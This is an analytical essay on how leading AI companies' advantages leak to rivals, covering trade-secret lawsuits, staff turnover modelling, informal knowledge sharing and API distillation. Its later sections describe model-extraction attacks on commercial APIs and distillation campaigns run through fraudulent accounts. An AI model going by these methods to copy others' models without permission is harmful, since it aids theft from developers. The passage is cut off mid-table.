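Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin thought xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI, their new employer. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI received the stolen files, built anything from them, or made a job conditional on them. The timing of the downloads and the use of Signal weren't enough to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. If a company were liable for what its recruits did before they joined, with no claim that it used what they took, it could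 be sued for hiring anyone who had improperly kept files from an old job.

An earlier success also hurt xAI's case against OpenAI. xAI had sued Li separately in August 2025, and within about a week it won a temporary order keeping him out of OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its material. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that Li therefore never worked at OpenAI, so xAI couldn't plausibly claim that OpenAI had used what he took. But the order against Li did more to protect xAI's lead than the larger lawsuit did.

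Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence, but she refused because a company should investigate before it sues. The amended complaint relied on a single event, a presentation Li gave to OpenAI's engineers while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that he disclosed how it had trained Grok 4 after the main training run, including its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results.

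On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI couldn't file it again. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a legal commentary, gives two reasons. The first concerned what OpenAI knew. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have thought this meant that the recruiting process was secret, and confidential material isn't always a trade secret. When an innocent explanation is equally plausible, the plaintiff has to give facts that tend to rule it out, and xAI gave none.

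Lin's second reason matters more for leakage. Even if Li did disclose secrets, xAI had claimed only that OpenAI's staff listened. Lin held that a company acquires a secret under the Act only if it actively does something to get it. Asking a candidate about past work doesn't count, since that is a routine part of hiring. A researcher who volunteers a former employer's methods in an interview is taking a legal risk, but the disclosure alone doesn't create one for the company that hears it.

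OpenAI would still have been liable if it had later used those methods with reason to know where they came from, but xAI had no way to show that it did. Beck Reed Riden's article argues that proving use may be the hardest problem in such cases, because even a model's builders can't trace most of its abilities to particular parts of its training. In older disputes, the evidence was often visible from outside. In one, a software company's product contained the same odd bugs as its rival's. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a rival founded by WeRide's former chief executive demonstrated advanced self-driving ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide. An expert said the rival couldn't have developed this independently so fast, and the judge issued an injunction. A fast release is weaker evidence of copying by a leading AI company, which releases new capabilities all the time and was already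 close behind.

xAI gave notice of appeal in July. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) quotes its opening brief, filed on 24 August, which says that Lin's decision sets "an impossibly high bar" for such claims and shows wrongdoers how to evade liability. The appeal is pending. xAI has a point about the difficulty: it needed evidence from inside OpenAI to reach the stage at which a court would order OpenAI to hand such evidence over. Lin herself didn't think the suit was baseless. On 30 September she refused to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees because its claims, though inadequate, weren't "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports. And she never decided whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI, so the dismissal isn't evidence that they didn't.

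A later suit suggests what might be enough. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over designs for consumer devices. According to Mondaq's account, Apple claims that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple executive, asked Apple staff to bring real parts and prototypes to their interviews. It also claims that an engineer who had moved to OpenAI used an Apple laptop he had kept to download confidential files. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets, and no court has tested Apple's account. If the account is true, OpenAI did much more than listen. It also helps Apple that its secrets were physical objects and drawings, whereas a company can get a rival's training method without anyone bringing it a physical object.

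### Waymo and Ding

In *Waymo v. Uber*, Waymo had the kind of evidence that xAI lacked. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, said that its engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, shortly before he resigned. He started a company called Otto, which Uber bought in 2016, and he then ran Uber's self-driving programme. Before the purchase, investigators hired by Uber had found that he still had Google material, and Uber had agreed to cover some of his legal risks. About a year after the downloads, Waymo became suspicious when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo engineer on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's.

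Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. That May, the judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue. Uber fired him soon afterwards. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential technology, though it denied having done so. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence in August 2020. President Trump pardoned him before he had served it.

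The Waymo injunction fits the general pattern. It removed one man and a set of files from one part of Uber's programme, but the programme carried on, and Uber's other engineers still knew anything he had told them in the previous year.

Unlike a civil suit, a criminal case can send someone to prison for copying a trade secret, even without proof that anyone used it. Under the criminal provisions reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The offense includes downloading, uploading or photographing a secret without permission, and attempts also count.

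The government used these provisions against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 he copied text from Google's internal files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal account. The files described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While still at Google, he became involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. He resigned in December 2023, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

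Google had some of the best computer security in the world, yet Ding went unnoticed for about a year and a half, using a simple method to get around its monitoring of file transfers. Prosecutors convicted him using the copies he left, and they could not have brought the same case if he had only passed on the information in a conversation in Beijing.

### Time in court and time in the lead

| Case | From the first alleged copying to the suit or charge | From then to the outcome | Outcome |
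|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Li* | Weeks | About a week | Temporary order; OpenAI withdrew its job offer |
| *xAI v. OpenAI* | A few months at most | Just under 9 months | Dismissal; appeal pending |
| *Waymo v. Uber* | 14 months | Just under 12 months | Settlement for shares worth about $245 million |
| *United States v. Ding* | 22 months | Almost 23 months | Conviction on 14 counts |

These times are long compared with how long a secret in AI stays valuable. OpenAI had the idea behind o1 for about ten months before the product's launch revealed that it worked. If a rival had stolen the idea at the start of that period and OpenAI had sued at once, a case as quick as Waymo's would still have been going on at launch. At the rate of algorithmic progress that RAND cites, the compute needed for a given result falls nearly threefold during a case as long as Waymo's. If that pace held, it would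 fall by a factor of about 45 over the 44 months from Ding's first copying to his conviction.

That comparison is a little unfair to the law. Some insights stay useful as others arrive, because they work together. The transformer, for example, is still in use. Courts can also act before a case ends, as the order against Li and the Waymo injunction show. In extreme cases, the Act even allows a judge to have stolen material seized without warning, with a hearing within seven days. But fast orders need clear evidence, which in practice means a record of someone copying files. If someone took the method only in their memory, the owner may not suspect anything until the rival's next model comes out, and can only then start collecting evidence. Damages may eventually compensate the owner, but they can't restore the months of lead it lost.

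The threat of a lawsuit can deter people from taking files, even if lawsuits are slow and uncommon. Li lost a job at OpenAI, Levandowski lost his at Uber, and Ding faces years in prison. Anyone who wants a long career in the American industry has good reason to take nothing when they leave. Companies that hire them also have reason to insist on this, which is why Counihan and colleagues recommend having new staff certify that they've brought nothing with them.

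The deterrent effect is hard to measure because thefts that never happened leave no record. Companies filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the Act took effect. The increase could reflect more theft, better detection or more willingness to sue. The deterrent is weakest against people who plan to leave the country. The Act covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or committed part of the offense in the United States, but American courts have little power over someone who is already in Beijing and intends to stay.

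The law does seem to protect files, which matters because a rival that can't get the weights, the training data or the pipeline has to build its own. But it adds little protection for small insights, which an engineer can explain from memory.

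## What departing staff take to rivals

An engineer who leaves an AI company without copying any files still knows which of its methods worked and which failed, and she can probably get the good ones working again elsewhere. She has usually promised not to reveal any of this, but xAI's failed suit against OpenAI suggests that it is hard for a former employer to prove she broke that promise.

Departing staff can save a rival work by remembering what failed. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ideas for fixing a training run that keeps breaking down, and only one of them works. If the team tests them in random order, it needs 10.5 tests on average to find the one that works. A recruit who remembers the answer cuts that to one. A recruit who remembers only that ten of them failed at her last job cuts it to 5.5, without mentioning anything her old employer used.

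She also takes her tacit skill, such as knowing which warning signs matter when a training run starts to go wrong. She leaves behind the code, the training data, the chips and the colleagues who understood the parts she didn't. A close rival has its own versions of all these and can use her knowledge within weeks.

### How often a secret leaves

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of people who know a secret. Let *N* be that number, *d* the share of them who leave each year, and *p* the share of leavers who join a rival that then uses what they know. The transfer rate, meaning the expected number of times a year that the secret reaches a rival this way, is

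*N* × *d* × *p*.

Suppose 15% of the people who know a secret leave each year (*d* = 0.15) and half of those who leave take it to a rival (*p* = 0.5). If 50 people know the secret, it reaches a rival 3.75 times a year on average, and the mean wait for the first transfer is about 3 months. If 5 people know it, the rate is 0.375 a year and the mean wait is 32 months. If *N* people know the secret and they leave independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one transfer within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*Ndpt*).

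| People who know | Transfers a year | Mean wait | Chance of a transfer within 6 months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 32 months | 17% | 31% |
| 15 | 1.125 | 11 months | 43% | 68% |
| 50 | 3.75 | 3 months | 85% | 98% |
| 150 | 11.25 | 1 month | over 99% | over 99% |

Compartments reduce the risk that an idea reaches a rival by limiting how many people know it. If 50 people at OpenAI had known the idea behind o1 during the ten months before its launch, the chance that at least one of them took it to a rival in that time would have been about 96%.

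The model uses the average employee's *d* for the people who know a secret, but they are not average employees. A company can pay its five most important researchers enough to make leaving unattractive, and some would stay out of loyalty anyway, both of which lower *d* for this group. But rivals also bid hardest for these researchers, so their *d* could just as well be higher.

The calculation also leaves out contracts and how knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a secret is useful for only a year, and departing staff must wait six months before joining a rival. Only those who leave in the first six months can then bring it to a rival in time. If 50 people know the secret, the chance that at least one does so falls from 98% to 85%, which hardly helps the company. If only 5 know it, the chance falls from 31% to 17%. A non-compete therefore helps most when few people know the secret.

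People often leave in groups. If the 50 people who know the idea leave at the same average rate but always in fives, and each group goes to one employer, a group joins a rival only 0.75 times a year on average, and the mean wait before the idea reaches a rival rises to 16 months. But the rival then gets five people who already know how to work together, as well as the idea.

### Whether contracts keep people in place

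California doesn't enforce non-competes, and its technology workers seem to change jobs unusually often. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used a monthly government household survey to compare college-educated men in the computer industries of 20 large metropolitan areas. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The difference appeared only in the computer industry, though the law covers every industry. Fallick and colleagues suggested that computer workers' skills transfer easily because different firms' products are built from similar parts. They said they couldn't separate the effect of the law from that of local culture.

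Michigan came closer to a real experiment. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but in March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban along with other old competition laws, apparently without noticing. Lawyers noticed within months and told their clients. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, a 2008 draft of a study by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that still did not enforce non-competes. Patents usually name the inventor's employer, so a change of employer between successive patents indicates a move. The method misses anyone who moved and never patented again.

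In the later estimate, from Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements*, mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the comparison states, because it levelled off in Michigan while it kept rising elsewhere. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow specialities, a group that probably includes most people who train frontier AI models.

In the model, an 8.1% cut in *d* lengthens the mean wait for a secret with 50 knowers only from 3.2 months to 3.5. Non-competes probably have more effect through *p*, by pushing people who do leave into other fields. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. Of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs, a quarter had left the industry, though none of them had been to court over the agreement. Mueller's *How Reduced Labor Mobility Can Lead to Inefficient Reallocation of Human Capital* also found that, among about half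 a million American inventors, those whose state made non-competes easier to enforce became 67% more likely to move to another industry. Those who moved for that reason became about 30% less productive.

If non-competes cut the departure rate *d* by 8.1% and took a quarter of leavers out of the field, the mean wait with 50 people who know the secret would still be only about 4.6 months, plus any time the remaining leavers had to sit out. Halving that number of people would lengthen the wait more than both effects combined.

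Non-competes also make it harder to hire from competitors. One Michigan lawyer told Marx and colleagues that employers there became less keen on them after realising that the "hiring shield" that stopped rivals from taking their staff also deprived them of a "hiring sword" for recruiting from rivals. A company with a clear technical lead should mind this less than its rivals, because it has more to lose from departures than to learn from recruits.

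### What the new employer gets

Most research on this question uses patents too. A patent lists the earlier inventions it builds on, so if a company starts citing another firm's patents after hiring an engineer from that firm, the engineer probably brought some knowledge along.

*Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry* (Song, 2000) identified 28 engineers who had patented for American chip firms and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. After moving, they produced 82 patents, which made 572 citations to earlier patents. Song matched each cited patent with an uncited one of the same type and date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's old employer significantly more often than the uncited ones, so the engineers were still building on what they had learned there.

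Samsung needed heavy spending as well as experienced recruits to catch up in advanced memory chips. It entered the business in 1983 and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, staffed with engineers from IBM, Intel and other American companies. Within six months the laboratory had mastered a licensed design and the process for making it. By 1989, 12 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had both studied and worked in the United States. Samsung also paid for licences, got full technical support from the makers of its equipment, and spent 12.6% of its sales on research. It took 11 years to become the first company to develop a 256-megabit memory chip. The recruits shortened that time by telling Samsung what to buy and how to get past technical obstacles.

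Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to gain knowledge from them if it was less committed to its own technical direction, if their expertise was far from what it already had, and if they worked outside its main line of business. Usually none of these conditions holds when a researcher moves between two leading AI companies. The new employer has its own way of training models, already knows most of what she knows, and puts her to work on its main product.

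That is some evidence that *p* is smaller than the share of leavers who join rivals, but not strong evidence, because patent citations mostly capture large, visible borrowings. A company that already trains models much as its rival does may need only one missing detail, which it could start using the same week without leaving a trace in a patent.

A recruit's knowledge also seems to spread slowly to her new colleagues. *Recruiting for Ideas* compares how often firms cited recruits' earlier patents before and after hiring them, using closely matched patents as a control. Recruits remained important to their new firms' use of those inventions for surprisingly long. This fits the idea that much of what they bring is tacit, and it means a rival that soon loses a recruit may not keep all of her knowledge.

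Knowledge also flows back to the company that lost the staff. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2012), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired those employees. Former colleagues presumably stay in touch, or at least pay attention to each other's work. The leading company gains less from this than its followers because it has less to learn.

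### Telling rivals without leaving

People who stay in their jobs also talk to competitors, sometimes with their managers' approval. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at the four largest American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, and at six others chosen at random. All ten firms said they routinely traded technical know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. He added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had named it as an exception, and it confirmed that it didn't trade.

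Engineers at different firms exchanged technical help as favours. An engineer with a problem would ring someone he had met at a conference, and would usually get the answer if it wasn't vital to that person's firm. He then owed that person a favour. Firms didn't bother with people who had nothing to offer.

Von Hippel explains this with a small model. Suppose two rivals each have one piece of know-how, which is worth *R* to a firm if both have it and *R* + Δ*R* if only that firm does. If neither shares, each has *R* + Δ*R*. If they swap, each has 2*R*, so both gain from swapping whenever *R* is larger than Δ*R*. A firm would do best by taking the other's know-how and giving nothing, which would leave it with 2*R* + Δ*R*, but it could do that only once.

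Engineers can share most know-how with rivals at little loss to their own firm, because any competent engineer could work it out in time and being the only firm to have it is worth little. Sharing is riskier when time is short. Aerospace engineers said they traded freely until an important government contract was coming up, stopped trading anything that might affect who won, and started again afterwards.

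Engineers sometimes misjudge what to share with competitors. One steel minimill was the only one able to roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton when ordinary wire rod cost $284 a ton to make. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

If AI researchers behave like steel engineers, they trade the many small tricks that any good team would eventually find, and keep quiet about the few that would change which company leads. This would help explain the impression, reported by a commenter on Shlegeris's post, that more information passes between the leading companies than from them to developers of open-weight models, who have less to give in return. If so, researchers would also stop sharing when their companies believe a decisive advance is close,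 as engineers do before an aerospace contract.

The transfer rate can also include secrets passed on in conversation. If each person who knows a secret has a chance *q* each year of telling it to someone at a rival who uses it, the rate becomes *N* × (*dp* + *q*). With the earlier values, *dp* is 0.075. A *q* of 0.05, or one such disclosure per person every 20 years on average, would raise the rate for 50 people from 3.75 to 6.25 a year. Nobody has measured *q* for AI companies, and it could easily matter more than departures.

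### Departures from AI companies

The best recent figures on departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (*Fortune*), reports that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about 2. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

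These ratios are a better measure of hiring than of leakage, since a company that hires fast can have a high ratio even if many people leave. But combined with headcount growth, they give a rough departure rate. If a company makes *r* hires per departure, it gains a net *r* − 1 people for each one who leaves, so yearly departures as a share of staff are about ln(1 + *g*)/(*r* − 1), where *g* is the yearly growth in headcount. Zeki puts that growth at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, which implies that about 14% of staff leave each year at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. These figures are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025.

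SignalFire, a venture-capital investor rather than an independent research body, measured retention directly in 2025 using its own database. It reported that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At a constant annual rate, those are losses of about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% a year. The two estimates for Anthropic may differ because Zeki leaves out non-technical staff and managers. People at a company whose shares are rising fast also have a good reason to delay leaving.

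Turnover on the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, provides a check over a longer period. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 2021 paper's 29 authors have since left, or about 11% a year. So the model's annual departure rate of 0.15 is about right for OpenAI and somewhat high for DeepMind and Anthropic.

Nolan also reports that, of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Together that is 60%, so *p* could be as high as 0.6 if the three companies used every recruit's knowledge. Suppose 50 people at DeepMind know a secret and 11% of them leave each year. The first of the three rivals would then get it after 3.6 months on average, but Anthropic would take almost 9 months and OpenAI almost 16. A company can therefore lose its lead over one competitor long before it loses it over the rest. Each transfer also creates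 a new group of people who know the secret and can also leave.

Some of the most experienced people start companies instead. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Two other DeepMind researchers had founded Reflection AI in 2024. A start-up has its founders' knowledge but must build its own code, data and team, so it takes longer than an established rival to threaten the leader, though it may not take much longer if it has a billion dollars for chips. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which is now the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

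Secrecy may drive some of these departures. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing in 2025, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and Zeki's founder told Nolan that its hiring position got worse over the same period. Other causes are possible, since staff complained about low morale and the turn towards products, and competitors offered a great deal of money. But researchers who want to publish have an obvious reason to leave a company that stops them. An embargo keeps a method out of the journals without reducing the number of employees who know it, so if it raises *d*, departing staff take more of the secret with them.

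### Whether hiring closes the gap

Outside AI, researchers have linked hiring to gains for the new employer. *Learning from Those Who Left* (2013) cites studies in which recruits brought product strategies and technical knowledge to semiconductor firms and increased product innovation at mutual funds. In *Learning by Hiring*, Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016) studied 94 American chemical engineering departments to find out when a new arrival improves the performance of the scientists already there. However, Marx and colleagues point to research in which moves between employers didn't necessarily improve performance.

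Zeki's figures for AI count people and don't link any hire to a better model. That link would be hard to establish from such data because, while hiring may help a company improve, researchers also want to join companies that are doing well. A company that hires many of a rival's staff and then improves might have improved without them. A convincing study would need a change in who could move that was unrelated to which company was ahead, something like Michigan's accidental repeal.

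## What rivals can learn from a product

Even a company that never lost an employee would reveal information to its rivals whenever it sold a product. They would learn that the technical advance behind it was possible, see the product's price and speed, and read whatever the company published about it. They could also use the product and train their own models on its answers, which would help them far more than the other information.

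### Proof that it can be done

A launch at least shows competitors that an idea works, even if it reveals no details. This is useful because laboratories turn down many ideas that might fail. Suppose an idea would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $500 million if it worked. A laboratory that thinks it has a 10% chance of success expects to get $50 million back, so it spends the money on something else. After a competitor launches a product built on the idea, the laboratory might raise its estimate to 80%. It would then expect to get $400 million back, so it would start work.

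A product launch shows rivals that a capability is possible, but they still have to work out which of the plausible methods produces it. A close competitor may already have half-finished projects in the same direction, and after the launch it knows which of them deserve more people. A company can also show that a capability is possible without selling anything, as Anthropic did when it published test results for Mythos.

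### Prices, speed and technical reports

Rivals can roughly estimate a model's size from how fast it generates text. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the chips must read the weights in use from memory. If the chips serving one user can read 25 terabytes a second and the user receives 100 tokens a second, the model can't be using more than about 250 gigabytes of weights per token. Rivals can make a similar estimate from the price if they assume the company isn't selling at a loss.

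Both estimates can be badly wrong, because outsiders may not know which chips the company uses, some techniques produce several tokens for each reading of the weights, and companies sometimes sell below cost. Even a correct estimate leaves out how the developer trained the model. But if a company suddenly cuts its price with no loss of quality, its competitors have reason to think there is a cheaper way to run such a model, and they can start looking for it.

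The most useful technical reports come from developers of open-weight models, since the leading American companies now reveal little about their methods. Readers can also check some of the reports' claims against the weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists replicating others' innovations as one way developers with less compute keep up. It notes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, so followers have had plenty to replicate.

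### How distillation works

A follower that wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software can start by collecting perhaps 100,000 pieces of broken code. It sends each one to the leader's model through an API, the paid connection that lets a customer's programs use a model, and saves the answers. It throws out the bad answers, which is easy in this case because it can run the repaired code. Then it trains its own model on the remaining pairs of broken and repaired code.

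The model reads a question *x* and assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token. The developer adjusts the weights to make the saved answer, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, more probable, by reducing

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

After enough examples, the follower's model (the student) answers new questions of the same kind much as the leader's model (the teacher) would.

In the method that Google researchers named distillation in 2015, a student model learned to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to all the possible outputs. A customer who receives only text gets much less information, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data, meaning training material that a model wrote. A rival can also have the teacher score the student's own attempts, then use reinforcement learning to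 make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Companies routinely distil their own models. For example, Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, in which a competitor copies a model without its developer's permission.

Distillation copies an ability without the method that produced it. The saved answers contain repaired code but not the scoring rules, the mix of training data or the failed experiments behind the model that wrote them. A follower that relies on distillation has to repeat it whenever the leader releases something better. Helen Toner heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she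 says distillation can't "steal" a whole model, though it can let a developer shorten or skip some phases of building one.

### Early attempts to copy commercial models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the outputs of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, to recover their last layers for under $20. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, which often correlates with a model's total size, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder. A rival could have learned something about a model's design this way, but the last layer is a small part of the model and can't be run on its own.

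Imitating a model's behaviour was easier, though the first results looked better than they were. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on conversations with ChatGPT, most of which users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers to 255 questions with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

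On tests of knowledge and coding, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one imitator gave an answer that was structured like ChatGPT's but entirely wrong. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues explained that the imitation data, perhaps a thousandth of the data used in a model's main training run, was too little to supply the missing knowledge.

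Narrow imitation worked much better. When researchers trained a model on about 6,000 factual questions and ChatGPT's answers to them, its accuracy on that kind of question quickly approached ChatGPT's. So even in 2023, a follower could copy one skill cheaply if it knew which skill it wanted.

### What reasoning added

The models of 2023 mostly gave short answers. Later ones wrote out long chains of reasoning first, which gave a model trained on their output much more to learn from. In its paper on R1, its reasoning model, DeepSeek reported that Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned more from a stronger model's solutions than from practising without them. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen-32B by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. That copy got 47% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. A second copy,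 trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, got 72.6%.

DeepSeek owned the teacher in that test, so it could train the student on the teacher's full reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a test with commercial teachers and a very small student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. On school-level word problems, the student got 0.76% right before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models, it got between 52% and 55%. On competition problems, its score rose from 1% to 11% with answers alone, and to between 12% and 16% with reasoning.

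The result for word problems probably overstates what the student gained. Meta's tuned version of the same model gets about three-quarters of such problems right, so the student already had most of the ability and was largely learning to show its working. On the harder problems, reasoning added only one to five percentage points beyond what the student gained from bare answers. Gudibande and colleagues' advice to start from a strong model still seems right.

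### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, and it published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It hid the reasoning from users and showed them a model-written summary instead, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. It also did not publish the training problems, the details of how it scored the model's attempts, or the model's size.

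DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released R1, along with the weights and the paper, on 20 January 2025. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, while o1, which OpenAI had released in full in December, scored 79.2%. OpenAI had the approach by November 2023, so R1 came at least 14 months after that, but only about four months after o1-preview.

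DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding correct answers and supplying no worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write longer reasoning and check its own work, and its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so for R1, DeepSeek trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. It later wrote that web pages it had collected contained a lot of text from OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't intentionally included such text in the final stage of V3's main training run.

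OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation soon after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). It repeated the charge in a letter to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026. In a passage quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had hidden where their requests came from. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had moved on from extracting reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine model-written data, large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferred answers.

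The American government has since sided with OpenAI. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says that DeepSeek had distilled American models since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. It lists a dozen of these models, but not o1. Most came out after R1 and could have helped with later versions of V3 and R1. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the period in which the advisory says DeepSeek used the models. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o are clearly old enough to have helped with the first R1, and neither is a reasoning model.

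DeepSeek may have inferred the approach from o1's launch, trained on American models' outputs and also done original work. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview was released, it published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Other groups have since used DeepSeek's published recipe to get similar effects on smaller models, so a developer doesn't need o1's hidden reasoning to make the method work. But the models they started from had probably also been trained on a lot of chatbot text, and DeepSeek might not have put so much effort into the approach if OpenAI hadn't shown that it worked.

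Outsiders can't tell from the model alone whether DeepSeek trained it on text requested from OpenAI's models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, proposes tests such as checking whether a model misidentifies itself. A model that identifies itself as ChatGPT must have learned from text about ChatGPT, but that text could have come from DeepSeek's requests or from the public web. OpenAI has records of what it believes DeepSeek requested, and DeepSeek knows what it trained on, but neither has published enough for anyone else to compare the requests with the training data.

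Even with complete records, it might not be possible to say how much time each cause saved, because their effects can overlap. As a hypothetical example, R1 might have taken 20 months with no help, 12 with o1's example alone, 14 with distillation alone, and 8 with both. If we count o1's example first, it saves eight months and distillation saves four, but if we count distillation first, each saves six.

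### The accusations of 2026

Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

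The requests focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and had used Claude to grade answers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

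Anthropic's second account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), named seven developers and gave much larger numbers than the first. One of them, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts for the other six and the daily averages calculated from those counts.

| Developer | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | Period of the September count | Average a day |
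|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
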